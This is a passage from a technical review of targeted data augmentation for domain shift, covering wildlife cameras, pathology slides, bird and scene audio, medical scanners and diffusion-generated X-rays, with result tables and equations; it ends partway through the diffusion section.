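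Stain jitter closed most of the gap between familiar and new hospitals, from 24 percentage points to 6. The gap narrowed only from 16 points to 14 on iWildCam and from 42 to 38 on BirdCalls. Gao and colleagues checked that the drop on BirdCalls comes from the change of microphones rather than harder recordings. A model trained on only 365 clips from the new microphones scored 51.9 on other clips from those microphones, compared with 23.9 for a model trained on the much larger set from the original nine microphones.

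### Effective robustness

A method can do better at new cameras because it does better everywhere. In 2021, Miller and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of many iWildCam models at familiar and new cameras, and the scores lie close to it. Effective robustness is how far a model's score on new domains exceeds the score this line predicts from its performance on familiar ones.

Gao and colleagues found that generic augmentations moved models along the line, while targeted pasting moved them above it. In a rough calculation from their published scores, a line through standard training and RandAugment has a slope of 1.29, and mixup and CutMix, two generic methods that combine pairs of images, fall almost exactly on it.

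| Method on iWildCam | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Distance above the rough line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 46.5 | 30.2 | 0 |
| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Targeted pasting | 50.2 | 36.5 | 1.5 |
| Pasting onto any background | 47.1 | 34.7 | 3.7 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 39.4 | 27.8 | 6.8 |

The last method penalizes features whose link to the label differs between cameras. It has the lowest score at new cameras in the table but the highest effective robustness, because its score fell even more at familiar cameras. Its effective robustness is also the least certain, because its scores are far from those of the models that define the line. Effective robustness helps explain where a gain comes from, but a developer choosing a model for a new site should compare scores on new domains.

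### Pasting onto any background

Gao and colleagues also tested how much the choice of background matters by pasting animals onto empty scenes from any training camera, and bird calls onto recordings from any region. This could place a leopard in a forest where leopards don't live.

| Macro F1 on unseen domains | Standard training | Any background | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 30.2 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
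| BirdCalls | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

Being selective helped on both datasets, and each difference is nearly three times its standard error. It helped more on BirdCalls, where the region almost determines which species are possible. On iWildCam, pasting only within the same country scored 36.7, about the same as the rule based on species. This suggests that the species rule preserves habitat, although only about half the cameras had a known rough location.

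Even so, pasting onto any background, without selection, produced 4.5 of the 6.3 points gained on iWildCam and 5.9 of the 10.0 gained on BirdCalls. The linear theory does not predict this, because such pasting is close to domain-invariant augmentation, which in the theory never beats standard training when data are unlimited.

In the theory, the excess risks of standard training and domain-invariant augmentation both scale with the strength of the link between habitat and species. A weak link would shrink both without changing which is larger, so it would not explain the result.

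Another possibility is that the augmentation left many images alone. Gao and colleagues altered each image with a probability that they tuned between 0.5 and 0.9, so 10% to 50% of images kept their real background. The linear model shows how much this matters. If training replaces the robust features in a fraction $p$ of examples, the weights on them shrink by a factor of $1-p$. With many domains, the excess risk is then

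$$p^2 C$$

where $C$ is the excess risk of ignoring habitat completely. Altering half the images costs a quarter of $C$, and altering 90% of them costs 81%. Leaving some images unaltered therefore limits the harm, but in this model it can't turn the harm into a gain.

Limited data could explain the gain. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, domain-invariant augmentation beat standard training when both examples and domains were few. BirdCalls has only 2,089 training clips from nine microphones. Macro F1 also weights every species equally, including rare ones that have few images even in a large dataset. Both pasted versions included random horizontal flips, which may also account for a little of the gain.

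The theory also may not capture how networks learn. In the linear model, training finds the correct weights for the animal's shape whether or not the background varies. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes a different process in ordinary classifiers. Once a network can classify most examples confidently by a shortcut, the loss on them flattens, and further training does little to teach it the features that matter. If the network can already identify the elephant from familiar trees, it may never learn to recognize elephants well. Varying the background would then improve its recognition of the animal itself, which could outweigh the loss of habitat information.

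Pasting onto any background may also help with species that only one training camera recorded, because, unlike the targeted rule, it gives them new backgrounds.

Gao and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. One way to do so would be to repeat the comparison with more images per camera. If scarce data is the cause, the advantage of pasting onto any background over standard training should shrink. Developers who do not know which sites share a habitat may still benefit from pasting onto any background, since it beat the best baseline by 1.4 points on iWildCam and 1.9 on BirdCalls.

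Many camera-trap projects now remove the background instead. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) describes an increasingly common procedure in which a detector finds the animal and a classifier receives only the cropped box. Cropping also removes most of the habitat, so the ablation suggests that it should help at new sites but could lose some of the accuracy that habitat information would add.

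### Smaller gains with pretrained networks

Gao and colleagues repeated two of the tests with CLIP, a large network that had already learned to match images with captions.

| Score on unseen domains | No targeted augmentation | Targeted augmentation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, original network | 65.2% | 90.5% | 25.3 |
| Camelyon17, CLIP | 96.0% | 97.1% | 1.1 |
| iWildCam, original network | 30.2 | 36.5 | 6.3 |
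| iWildCam, CLIP | 43.5 | 45.5 | 2.0 |

CLIP without targeted augmentation did better than the smaller networks with it. On the slides, CLIP made few errors to begin with, and stain jitter also removed a smaller share of them, 28% compared with 73% for the original network.

CLIP differs from the original networks in size and design as well as in pretraining. The original Camelyon17 network started from random weights, while the iWildCam one had already trained on ImageNet. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a better-matched comparison in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*. For the slides, they used the same network design as Gao and colleagues, but first trained it on unlabeled images, including some from the target domain. Without targeted augmentation, it reached 91.4% at the new hospital, slightly above the 90.5% that stain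 jitter achieved from random weights. Pretraining can thus replace much of the benefit of stain jitter. The same approach helped far less with new camera locations, bringing iWildCam to only 31.2, one point above Gao and colleagues' standard training.

### Augmentation without hand design

Copying animals and recoloring dyes each require someone to analyze the dataset first. Wang and colleagues designed an augmentation, Frequency-Pixel Connect, to work without this analysis. It uses the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (strength) and a phase (position). Amplitudes mostly carry overall appearance, such as color and texture, while phases carry the arrangement of objects.

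The method takes a labeled training image and an unlabeled image from the target domain, blends their amplitudes and keeps the training image's phases. The result should show the original object in the style of the new domain. Because blending amplitudes can blur details, the method also blends the pixels of the two images directly and mixes the two results.

Its successor, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *D-GAP*, chooses how strongly to blend each frequency. It measures how much the classifier's loss would change if the amplitude $A_1$ of the training image changed at that frequency, and converts this sensitivity into a blending weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

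$$A_{\text{mix}} = (1-w)A_1 + wA_2$$

Here $A_2$ is the amplitude of the target image. The method mixes in more of the target image at frequencies that strongly influence the model, on the theory that the model relies on them too much.

| Score on unseen domains | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining, no augmentation | 31.2 | 91.4% | 30.1 |
| Pixel blending only | 29.1 | 69.8% | 32.4 |
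| Frequency-Pixel Connect | 36.3 | 96.3% | 38.3 |
| D-GAP with a fixed low-frequency blend | 36.0 | 96.1% | 38.4 |
| D-GAP | 36.8 | 96.4% | 40.7 |

Both methods match or exceed the scores that Gao and colleagues obtained with hand-designed augmentations, but the comparison is uneven because the two methods also used pretraining and unlabeled target images. The 5.0 points that D-GAP adds on Camelyon17 are therefore a better estimate of its effect than its 5.9-point lead over stain jitter.

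Blending pixels alone lowered accuracy at the new hospital by more than 21 points. Blending two tissue patches can obscure the cells that identify a tumor, so this result fits the warning that an augmentation must preserve the evidence for the label.

The sensitivity measure adds less than the blending itself. It gained 0.3 to 2.3 points over a fixed blend of low frequencies on the three datasets, and it made each training step take 3.7 times as long as in standard training. To support the idea behind the measure, Wang and colleagues compared the most influential frequencies in pairs of images. These frequencies overlapped slightly more for images of different classes in the same domain than for images of the same class in different domains (0.555 against 0.545 for the top tenth of frequencies on one dataset).

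On a fourth dataset, D-GAP raised accuracy from 54.3% to 83.4% when a model trained on galaxy images from one sky survey classified images from another. The comparison on this dataset included no hand-designed augmentation.

Wang and colleagues explain these gains with "connectivity". To measure it, they train a classifier to separate two sets of images, such as tumor patches from two hospitals, and record its error rate. A high error rate means the sets are well connected. They write $\alpha$ for the connectivity of sets that differ only in domain, $\beta$ for sets that differ only in class, and $\gamma$ for sets that differ in both. Accuracy on the target domain should increase with the ratios $\alpha/\gamma$ and $\beta/\gamma$.

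Their own figures for stain jitter contradict this account. On Camelyon17, jitter lowered $\alpha/\gamma$ from 7.50 to 7.25 and $\beta/\gamma$ from 94.5 to 29.0, so accuracy should have fallen, but it rose by 25 points in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The ratios may also be unstable, since $\gamma$ is only 0.002 to 0.004 in these cases.

Li and colleagues train a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, with the class as an input. To classify a patch, they add noise and check whether the model removes it more accurately when given the label "tumor" or "normal". This requires neither hand-designed augmentations nor images from the new hospital. Because the model has to reproduce the whole image, it must keep learning other features even after it finds a shortcut. On Camelyon17, its accuracy at the new hospital was 90.8%, compared with 78.3% for standard training.

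That 78.3% is 13 points higher than the 65.2% Gao and colleagues report for standard training on the same data. The two studies used different networks and rules for choosing the final version of the model. These choices can affect scores as much as the method being tested, so gains within a study are more informative than scores compared across studies.

### Hospital traces in pathology foundation models

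Many laboratories now build slide classifiers by fitting a small classifier to the features of a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on unlabeled slides, instead of training from scratch. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve such models with ordinary image networks. The foundation models were more robust to altered images and new domains, but increasing their size beyond medium brought little further benefit.

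The features of pathology foundation models still reveal which hospital an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten models it tested strongly encoded the hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarizes that study, reports that a classifier could identify the hospital from the features of nine of the ten models with 93–99% accuracy.

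Features that reveal which hospital an image came from can be harmless, as the photoacoustic study showed for devices, but here they were linked to errors. When classifiers built on these features got the cancer type wrong, they tended to confuse the image with images of another type from the same hospital.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, tested 20 models on a benchmark called PathoROB. Its main measure, the robustness index, looks at each patch's nearest neighbors in the model's feature space:

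$$\text{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

$SO$ is the number of neighbors of the same class from other hospitals, and $OS$ is the number of neighbors of other classes from the same hospital. An index of 1 means that tissue type determines which patches are similar, and 0 means that the hospital does. The 20 models scored from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, and a low index was associated with worse performance on new hospitals.

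*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the index leaves out patches with no neighbors of either kind, so two models' scores may describe different patches. The index also gives one number for a whole dataset, which can hide a small set of patches on which the model is especially unreliable.

### Stain normalization and augmentation for foundation models

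Stain jitter varies color during training, whereas stain normalization standardizes the color of every image before it reaches the model. Kömen and colleagues tested normalization together with batch correction, which adjusts the features to remove systematic differences between hospitals. The combination reduced the loss of accuracy at other hospitals but did not eliminate it.

Normalization can also do harm. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) reports its effect on three foundation models in three settings outside the training data, and it helped in only some of them. In one setting, it changed UNI's accuracy by 13 points and Prov-GigaPath's by 12 points in the opposite direction. One possible reason, from *SemaNorm* (2026), is that conventional normalization alters more than color, since it shifted the features even of models that were already insensitive to stain. The paper's own normalizer,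 which learns to preserve cell shape and the model's features, improved results for stain-sensitive models.

Images from different hospitals also differ in more than color. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted the features that one model, Phikon-v2, produced for patches from the five Camelyon hospitals. Patches from the three hospitals that used the same scanner formed one cluster, while the other two hospitals, each with its own scanner, formed separate clusters. The main groupings did not correspond to tumor and normal tissue. Jittering the dyes would not remove differences between scanners in sharpness or image compression.

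These researchers therefore retrained the foundation models themselves. This raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, and the retraining used no data from the five Camelyon hospitals. The table also gives each model's average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumors and predicting mutations.

| Model | Robustness index, before → after | Average task score, before → after |
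|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.48 → 0.63 | 53.3 → 55.0 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 → 0.81 | 54.1 → 55.8 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 → 0.92 | 54.6 → 58.0 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.89 → 0.92 | 54.0 → 55.8 |

Task scores improved for all ten models, but not in proportion to the change in the index. GenBio-PathFM gained as much as Phikon-v2 although its index hardly changed. The retraining may therefore have improved the features in ways unrelated to hospitals. This is hard for outsiders to check because the paper does not describe the training procedure.

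*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an open alternative called SPECTRA, which uses real color changes instead of artificial ones. It takes slides that show the same tissue under different stains and scanners, and trains the model to give matching patches similar features and other patches different ones. The robustness index increased for all seven models tested, to about 0.9 for most, but the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so these scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Accuracy in classifying patches by their nearest neighbors changed by at most half a percentage point on the same datasets, so making the hospital harder to detect did not by itself make tissue easier to recognize.

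There is not as much direct evidence on augmentation. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, used strong augmentation to train a small add-on to a foundation model and found fewer traces of the source dataset in its features. None of these studies measures what stain jitter alone adds to a pathology foundation model at a new hospital. The closest measurement is the 1.1 points that stain jitter added to CLIP.

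### What targeted augmentation requires

Pasting requires separating the object from its surroundings. Software can outline the animals in wildlife images, but an animal that the detector misses can't be pasted. For the bird recordings, experts had to mark each call in time and frequency. Many medical images can't be separated this way, because the scanner affects how the tissue itself looks as well as the area around it.

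Targeted augmentation also requires knowing which differences are spurious. Stain jitter relies on decades-old knowledge of how dyes absorb light, and regional pasting relies on knowing that bird species differ between Hawaii and the Amazon. Frequency blending reduces the need for such knowledge, but it requires images from the new site before the model goes into use, and a hospital buying a finished product may not be able to provide them.

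Gao and colleagues used labeled images from additional cameras (for iWildCam) and a fourth hospital (for Camelyon17) to choose the final models and the strength of each augmentation. A developer with data from only three hospitals would have to train on two and use the third to make these choices.

The largest gain in these experiments, on Camelyon17, comes from a single test hospital. Gao and colleagues trained each model 20 times, and their standard error of 0.9 points measures variation between training runs but not between hospitals. BirdCalls has only three test microphones. Several of the later pathology studies also use data from the same five Dutch hospitals, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of different hospitals.

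*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that tests on unseen cameras don't match what ecologists need, because ecologists run cameras for long periods and can adapt a model as pictures arrive. For them, the relevant comparison is between targeted augmentation and labeling a few hundred images from the new camera.

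## Tests on recording devices and scanners unseen in training

Engineers can measure how a microphone or scanner changes a signal, so developers can often imitate a new device more accurately than a new habitat. Much of the evidence comes from acoustic scene classification, in which a model hears a short clip and names the type of place, such as a park, a tram or a shopping mall.

*Device-Robust Acoustic Scene Classification via Impulse Response Augmentation* (Morocutti, Schmid and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings from several European cities. The training set has 102,150 clips from one high-quality microphone, device A, and about 7,500 from each of five other devices: a phone, an action camera and three simulated devices. Device A therefore supplies nearly three quarters of the clips. The test set gives equal weight to nine devices, three of which do not appear in training. In earlier competitions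 on these recordings, accuracy was up to 15 percentage points lower on unseen devices than on device A.

### Two ways to imitate another microphone

Every microphone picks up some frequencies more strongly than others. Its impulse response $h$, the signal it produces when it receives a single very short click, captures this behavior. Convolution applies the response to a recording $x$:

$$x'(t) = \sum_k h(k)\,x(t-k)$$

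Each new sample is a weighted sum of the current and earlier samples. Morocutti and colleagues collected 66 measured responses, mostly from vintage microphones, and during training applied a randomly chosen one to some clips from device A. The result sounds roughly as if another microphone had recorded the same street, so the label stays correct.

The model receives each clip as a spectrogram, usually on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, convolution with a short response becomes addition:

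$$\log|X'(f,t)|^2 \approx \log|X(f,t)|^2 + \log|H(f)|^2$$

A microphone that halves the amplitude in one frequency band lowers every value in that band by about 6 decibels, whatever the sound. It changes the band's average level but not how the level rises and falls over time.

Freq-MixStyle exploits this regularity without any measured responses. For each frequency band $f$, it computes the mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$ of the spectrogram, then mixes them with the values $\tilde\mu_f$ and $\tilde\sigma_f$ from another training clip:

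$$x'_f = \big(\rho\,\sigma_f + (1-\rho)\,\tilde\sigma_f\big)\,\frac{x_f - \mu_f}{\sigma_f} + \rho\,\mu_f + (1-\rho)\,\tilde\mu_f$$

The proportion $\rho$ is random, and the clip keeps its own label. If a band averages −20 decibels in a tram recording and −40 in a park recording, then with $\rho = 0.7$ the altered tram recording averages −26. This changes more than the device's effect on the recording, because a band's average level also depends on the scene, such as the low-frequency rumble of a tram. Impulse responses fit the definition of targeted augmentation better, since they leave the scene's sound in place.

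### Results on simulated microphones

The table gives accuracy for CP-ResNet, a convolutional network with about 4 million parameters, on one-second clips.

| Training | Device A | Real devices, all seen in training | Simulated devices seen in training | Simulated devices not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.8% | 65.7% | 55.6% | 48.3% |
| Impulse responses | 70.9% | 66.0% | 58.4% | 52.9% |
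| Freq-MixStyle | 71.7% | 65.7% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Both | 69.2% | 64.9% | 61.4% | 59.3% |

Together the two methods added 11 points on unseen devices. Freq-MixStyle contributed more, even though it needs no measurements. This is possibly because it takes band levels from the simulated devices in the training set, which may resemble the unseen devices more than vintage microphones do.

The gains came entirely from simulated devices. Average accuracy on the three real devices fell by 0.8 points. The dataset's creators made the simulated devices by applying impulse responses to recordings from device A, one of the real devices, and the augmentation uses the same operation. The test therefore favors the method, and every real microphone in it also appeared in training.

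Accuracy on device A can also fall. With both methods on ten-second clips, a smaller network with fewer than 128,000 parameters gained 3.2 points on unseen devices (49.8% to 53.0%) but lost 5.2 points on device A (72.3% to 67.1%). If all other recordings came from devices like the unseen ones, using both methods would lower average accuracy whenever more than about 38% of the recordings came from device A. Impulse responses alone were a better compromise for this network, lowering accuracy on device A by 1.3 points and giving the highest accuracy across all nine devices.

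Morocutti and colleagues also tested PaSST, a transformer with 85 million parameters. It had already been trained on AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube clips recorded on devices of widely varying quality.

| Accuracy on unseen devices | Standard training | Both methods |
|---|---|---|
| CP-ResNet, ten-second clips | 61.3% | 68.7% |
| PaSST, ten-second clips | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| PaSST, one-second clips | 55.9% | 59.2% |

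On ten-second clips, PaSST gained nothing from the combination and 0.7 points from impulse responses alone. Even without impulse responses, it was only 6 points less accurate on unseen devices than on device A, compared with 21 points for CP-ResNet. Morocutti and colleagues explain that PaSST had trained on ten-second clips, so it could fully use the robustness it had already acquired on clips of that length. The two networks also differ in size and design, but PaSST's small gain is consistent with the small benefit of stain jitter for CLIP.

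### A real microphone in the 2025 DCASE challenge

DCASE, an annual competition in recognizing sounds and scenes, includes a test on a real microphone that recorded none of the training clips. *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Teams could use a quarter of the original training set plus approved outside data, and each model had to fit into 128 kilobytes. Of the five unknown devices in the final test, four were simulated and one, device D, was a real consumer device. The organizers' baseline already used Freq-MixStyle.

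The results by device from DCASE (2025) show how much the two kinds of test differ.

| System | Device D, real | Average of the four simulated devices |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 47.5% | 58.3% |
| Second place | 49.3% | 56.9% |
| Third place | 42.1% | 58.2% |
| Sixth place | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Baseline | 47.5% | 49.4% |

The winner beat the baseline by 9 points on unknown simulated devices but only matched it on device D. Eleven teams beat the baseline overall. Of these teams' best systems, ten also beat it on the simulated devices, but only five beat it on device D.

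Six of the eleven teams used impulse responses. Their accuracy on device D ranged from 41.4% to 53.0%, while the other five teams ranged from 42.1% to 51.7%. The teams also differed in network design and pretraining, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the augmentation, but there is no sign that impulse responses helped models on device D. Phones and cameras may adjust the volume automatically, compress the sound or add their own noise, and an impulse response reproduces none of these effects. The comparison also covers only one real device, which is a small sample.

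New locations affected scores much less than new devices did. The winning entry scored 62.1% in two cities absent from training and 61.4% in the others, compared with 56.2% on unknown devices and 64.1% on known ones.

### More varied recordings and separate models

In *Domain-Specific External Data Pre-Training and Device-Aware Distillation*, the winners, Karasin, Olariu and colleagues (2025), trained a small network to reproduce the predictions of larger ones, two of which had already been trained on AudioSet. They also used another collection of 76,115 scene recordings, mostly from contributors in Korea. According to Schmid and colleagues, pretraining on this collection raised the accuracy of two convolutional networks by 3.4 and 6.1 points but improved pretrained transformers little or not at all. The transformers had probably already learned from AudioSet what they could have learned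 from the new recordings. The experiment does not separate the benefit of more devices from that of more scenes.

The competition organizers also told teams which known device had made each recording, so teams could give each device its own model. The organizers trained their baseline on all devices, then fine-tuned a copy for each known device on that device's clips. This raised accuracy from 54.2% to 59.1% on the action camera and from 62.8% to 64.0% on device A. A developer who knows which device is in use can therefore recover some of the accuracy that a shared model loses on that device. Accuracy on unknown devices does not change, because the shared model still classifies their recordings.

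### Scanners and regularized training

Augmentation has more room to improve performance on unseen scanners for some types of medical imaging than for others. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, a 2024 comparison of imaging types, found that a change of scanner reduced performance most for MRI, moderately for X-rays and very little for CT. Much of the difference is probably because CT scanners report values on a scale calibrated to air and water, whereas brightness in most MRI scans has no fixed unit.

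One response is to change the training objective instead of the images. *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a benchmark of six such domain generalization methods, which mainly regularize training. Researchers held out one domain at a time and trained on the rest. They used MRI scans from the ProstateNet collection to grade the aggressiveness of prostate cancer and mammograms from the DMIST collection to classify breast density.

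The best method on ProstateNet, Fish, encourages the network to learn what different domains have in common. Let $L_i$ be the loss on domain $i$ and $G_i$ its gradient, which shows how that loss responds to each of the network's weights. With $D$ training domains, Fish aims to minimize

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_i L_i \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{2}{D(D-1)}\sum_{i<j} G_i \cdot G_j$$

The product $G_i \cdot G_j$ is positive when a small change to the weights that improves results on one scanner also improves them on the other, and negative when it worsens them on the other. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much this agreement counts.

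Fish reached an average AUROC of 0.678 on unseen domains, compared with 0.613 for standard training. The difference is statistically significant, but 0.678 is closer to random guessing (0.5) than to perfect ranking (1.0). Yesil reports similar improvements for breast density, but a gap between familiar and unfamiliar scanners remained on both tasks. Agreement between training scanners cannot guarantee agreement with a new one. These results also do not show whether altering the images would have helped more.

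### Borrowing colors from other images

Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked*, test an augmentation called Colorist that closely resembles Freq-MixStyle. It works on the red, green and blue channels of an image instead of frequency bands, and takes over another image's statistics completely instead of mixing them. A pixel value $x$ in one channel becomes

$$x' = (x - \mu_c)\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_c} + \mu_s$$

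where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the original image, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ those in a second image drawn at random from the training set. Every pixel stays in place, and brighter pixels stay brighter than darker ones, except where values exceed the permitted range. This affected 2.35% of pixels in a check on colon tissue images.

All the results are for classification. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of each class's accuracy, for five of the seven shifts tested. The other two shifts concern skin tone.

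| What changes between training and use | Classes | No augmentation | Color jitter | Colorist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (Camelyon17) | 2 | 63% | 94% | 93% |
| Stain and organ | 2 | 61% | 71% | 87% |
| Source of blood-cell images | 13 | 31% | 50% | 44% |
| Bone marrow to blood | 13 | 16% | 36% | 46% |
| Camera for photographing the retina | 5 | 22% | 19% | 21% |

Borrowing real colors, as Colorist does, works no better than ordinary color jitter on Camelyon17 but much better in the second row. The training slides there show breast cancer in the usual pink and purple dyes, while the test slides show colorectal cancer with an antibody stain. Colorist borrowed colors only from training slides, so the network never saw the new stain. An augmentation can therefore help without exactly reproducing the new device or stain, if it varies the misleading property so much that the network stops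 relying on it. This may not work for a device that differs in some property the augmentation never varies, as device D might.

The retinal camera experiment does not really test the method, because every method Doerrich and colleagues tried scored between 17% and 26%, and random guessing among the five classes would score 20%. They attribute the poor results to the number of classes and their very unequal sizes, which changing colors cannot correct.

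They also varied how often training applied Colorist, in steps of five percentage points from never to always.

| Share of training images altered | Seven shifted datasets | Twelve datasets without a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 30% | 54.4% | 79.5% |
| 100% | 53.6% | 75.8% |

On shifted data, altering 30% of the images gave the full benefit, and altering more made almost no difference. On familiar data, altering 10% of the images did almost as well as altering 30% (79.2%). Altering every image scored 3.7 points lower than altering 30%, and on eight of the twelve datasets it scored more than two points below the best setting for that dataset. The paper compares the settings on test data, so 30% may look slightly better than it is.

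The linear example of Gao and colleagues, with one training domain, shows why altering a minority of examples can be enough. Without augmentation, the spurious feature had a weight of 0.47, and the squared error on new domains was 5.46. If training redraws that feature in only 30% of examples, solving for the weights again gives 0.84 on the robust feature and 0.10 on the spurious one. The error falls to 1.07, close to the 0.91 that full augmentation achieves. Most of the weight moves to the robust feature because it predicts the label better once the spurious feature is wrong in some examples. The example does not explain the whole pattern, because most of its extra error in the training domain also appears by 30%, whereas Colorist did not hurt performance on familiar data at that level.

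Developers can adjust the brightness of grayscale images in a similar way. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) classifies breast density in mammograms from different manufacturers' machines. It uses histogram matching, which changes pixel values until dark, medium and bright pixels occur in the same proportions as in a reference image. It matches only the breast, so the size of the black background has no influence. On two outside datasets, the method significantly outperformed MixStyle, from which Freq-MixStyle derives. The choice of reference image matters because dense tissue appears white, so matching a fatty breast to a dense one could make it look dense and invalidate its label.

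### Simulated X-rays for segmentation

Segmentation models mark which pixels belong to each organ instead of assigning one label to the whole image, so their results do not transfer directly to classifiers. Researchers usually score them by the Dice coefficient. If $A$ is the region the model marks and $B$ the correct region,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

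Butoi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2026) trained FleXray, a segmentation model, mainly on simulated X-rays. They took CT scans of 2,159 people, with the organs already outlined, and calculated what an X-ray machine would record from different angles and distances, so one scan can supply many labeled images. On eight real X-ray datasets not used in training, FleXray's average Dice score was 0.875, compared with 0.914 for networks trained separately on each dataset. On one dataset with few training images and many viewing angles, FleXray did better than the specialized network (0.915 against 0.866), presumably because the simulation covered the angles more fully than the real training images.

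Butoi and colleagues then removed parts of the recipe. Attenuation randomization, which varies how strongly each organ absorbs X-rays, raised the average score over all datasets only from 0.863 to 0.870, but it helped some groups more than others. On a dataset of chest X-rays, it raised the score for lungs with pneumonia, which are denser than usual, from 0.894 to 0.914, while the score for healthy lungs barely changed (0.945 to 0.946). The number of pneumonia images with a score below 0.85 fell from 122 to 50. The augmentation improved the group that differed in the property it varied, although that difference came from disease and not from the scanner.

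The other part used an image generator to add text, scatter and scanner artifacts to simulated X-rays. The average score was 0.870 with or without this step, but scores for ribs 5 to 10 rose by 3.9 points out of 100. The gain was largest for the lowest of these ribs, which the abdominal organs obscure in the plain simulations.

### Random filters and invariant features

Developers who have no measurements of other scanners can filter images at random. One method, GIN, passes each training scan through small networks with random weights, much as impulse response augmentation passes a recording through a measured filter. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) compared GIN with other methods for segmenting three-dimensional scans. The table gives Dice scores multiplied by 100 for four of the paper's six tests.

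| Target and type of shift | Standard training | GIN | GIN plus spatial mixing | MixStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, imaging type | 57.4 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 53.9 |
| Brain tumors, MRI sequence | 38.9 | 29.9 | 44.7 | 40.7 |
| Brain arteries, imaging type | 24.6 | 17.9 | 37.6 | 27.9 |
| Prostate, hospital | 83.0 | 82.1 | 84.1 | 82.3 |

GIN scored higher than standard training in three of the six tests and lower in the other three. Adding spatial mixing, which blends differently filtered versions of a scan in different places, raised its score above standard training in all six. MixStyle changed the scores little, although its audio version had worked well on simulated microphones. The differences were smallest in the only test between hospitals, because standard training already scored 83.0 there.

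As an alternative to augmentation, Diaz and colleagues also trained models only on features from a network trained on synthetic scans. These features stay nearly the same when the scanner or imaging type changes. Models trained this way did no better than models trained on the original scans with heavy augmentation.

Their explanation is that invariant features leave out useful information. Let $X_s$ be the stable features, $X_u$ the original scan, $Y$ the correct label and $H_e$ the uncertainty (entropy) that remains about the label in domain $e$. If the scan contains any information about the label that the stable features lack, then

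$$H_e(Y \mid X_s, X_u) < H_e(Y \mid X_s)$$

Within a single domain, the best possible model that uses both sources therefore beats the best possible model that uses only the stable features. But a model that has never been trained on data from a particular scanner has not learned how the additional information relates to the label there, and using that information may make it perform worse.

Their method, MaskGen, gives the model both sources and randomly hides some of the inputs during training. In a simplified version that hides at most one source at a time, the training loss is

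$$\pi_{\text{both}}R_{\text{both}} + \pi_u R_u + \pi_s R_s$$

where each $\pi$ is the probability of a case and $R$ is the risk when the model sees both sources, only the scan or only the stable features. A model that ignored the stable features would do badly whenever the scan was hidden, so training pushes it to use them. The scan remains available for whatever the stable features miss. However, nothing in this objective identifies which details of the scan will still be informative on a new scanner. In the DCASE baseline, labeled clips from each known device provided that information, and device D had none.

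## Generated images for under-represented groups

Recoloring a slide or filtering a scan changes how the image looks, but the image still shows the same patient. If a training set contains few X-rays of Asian women over 80, adjusting their contrast won't add X-rays of other women in that group. Researchers therefore train image generators that take a diagnosis and a patient group as input and produce new images to match.

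### How a diffusion model makes an image of a chosen group

CAMEL's CycleGAN translated existing photographs from one group to another. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which can build an image from random noise. Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, describe a typical design. Training takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

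$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. With the settings Rehman and colleagues use, the image has about 28% of its original strength halfway through and less than 1% at the end. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image, the step and a description $c$, for example one that asks for pneumonia in a 55-year-old man, and learns to predict the noise by minimizing

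$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

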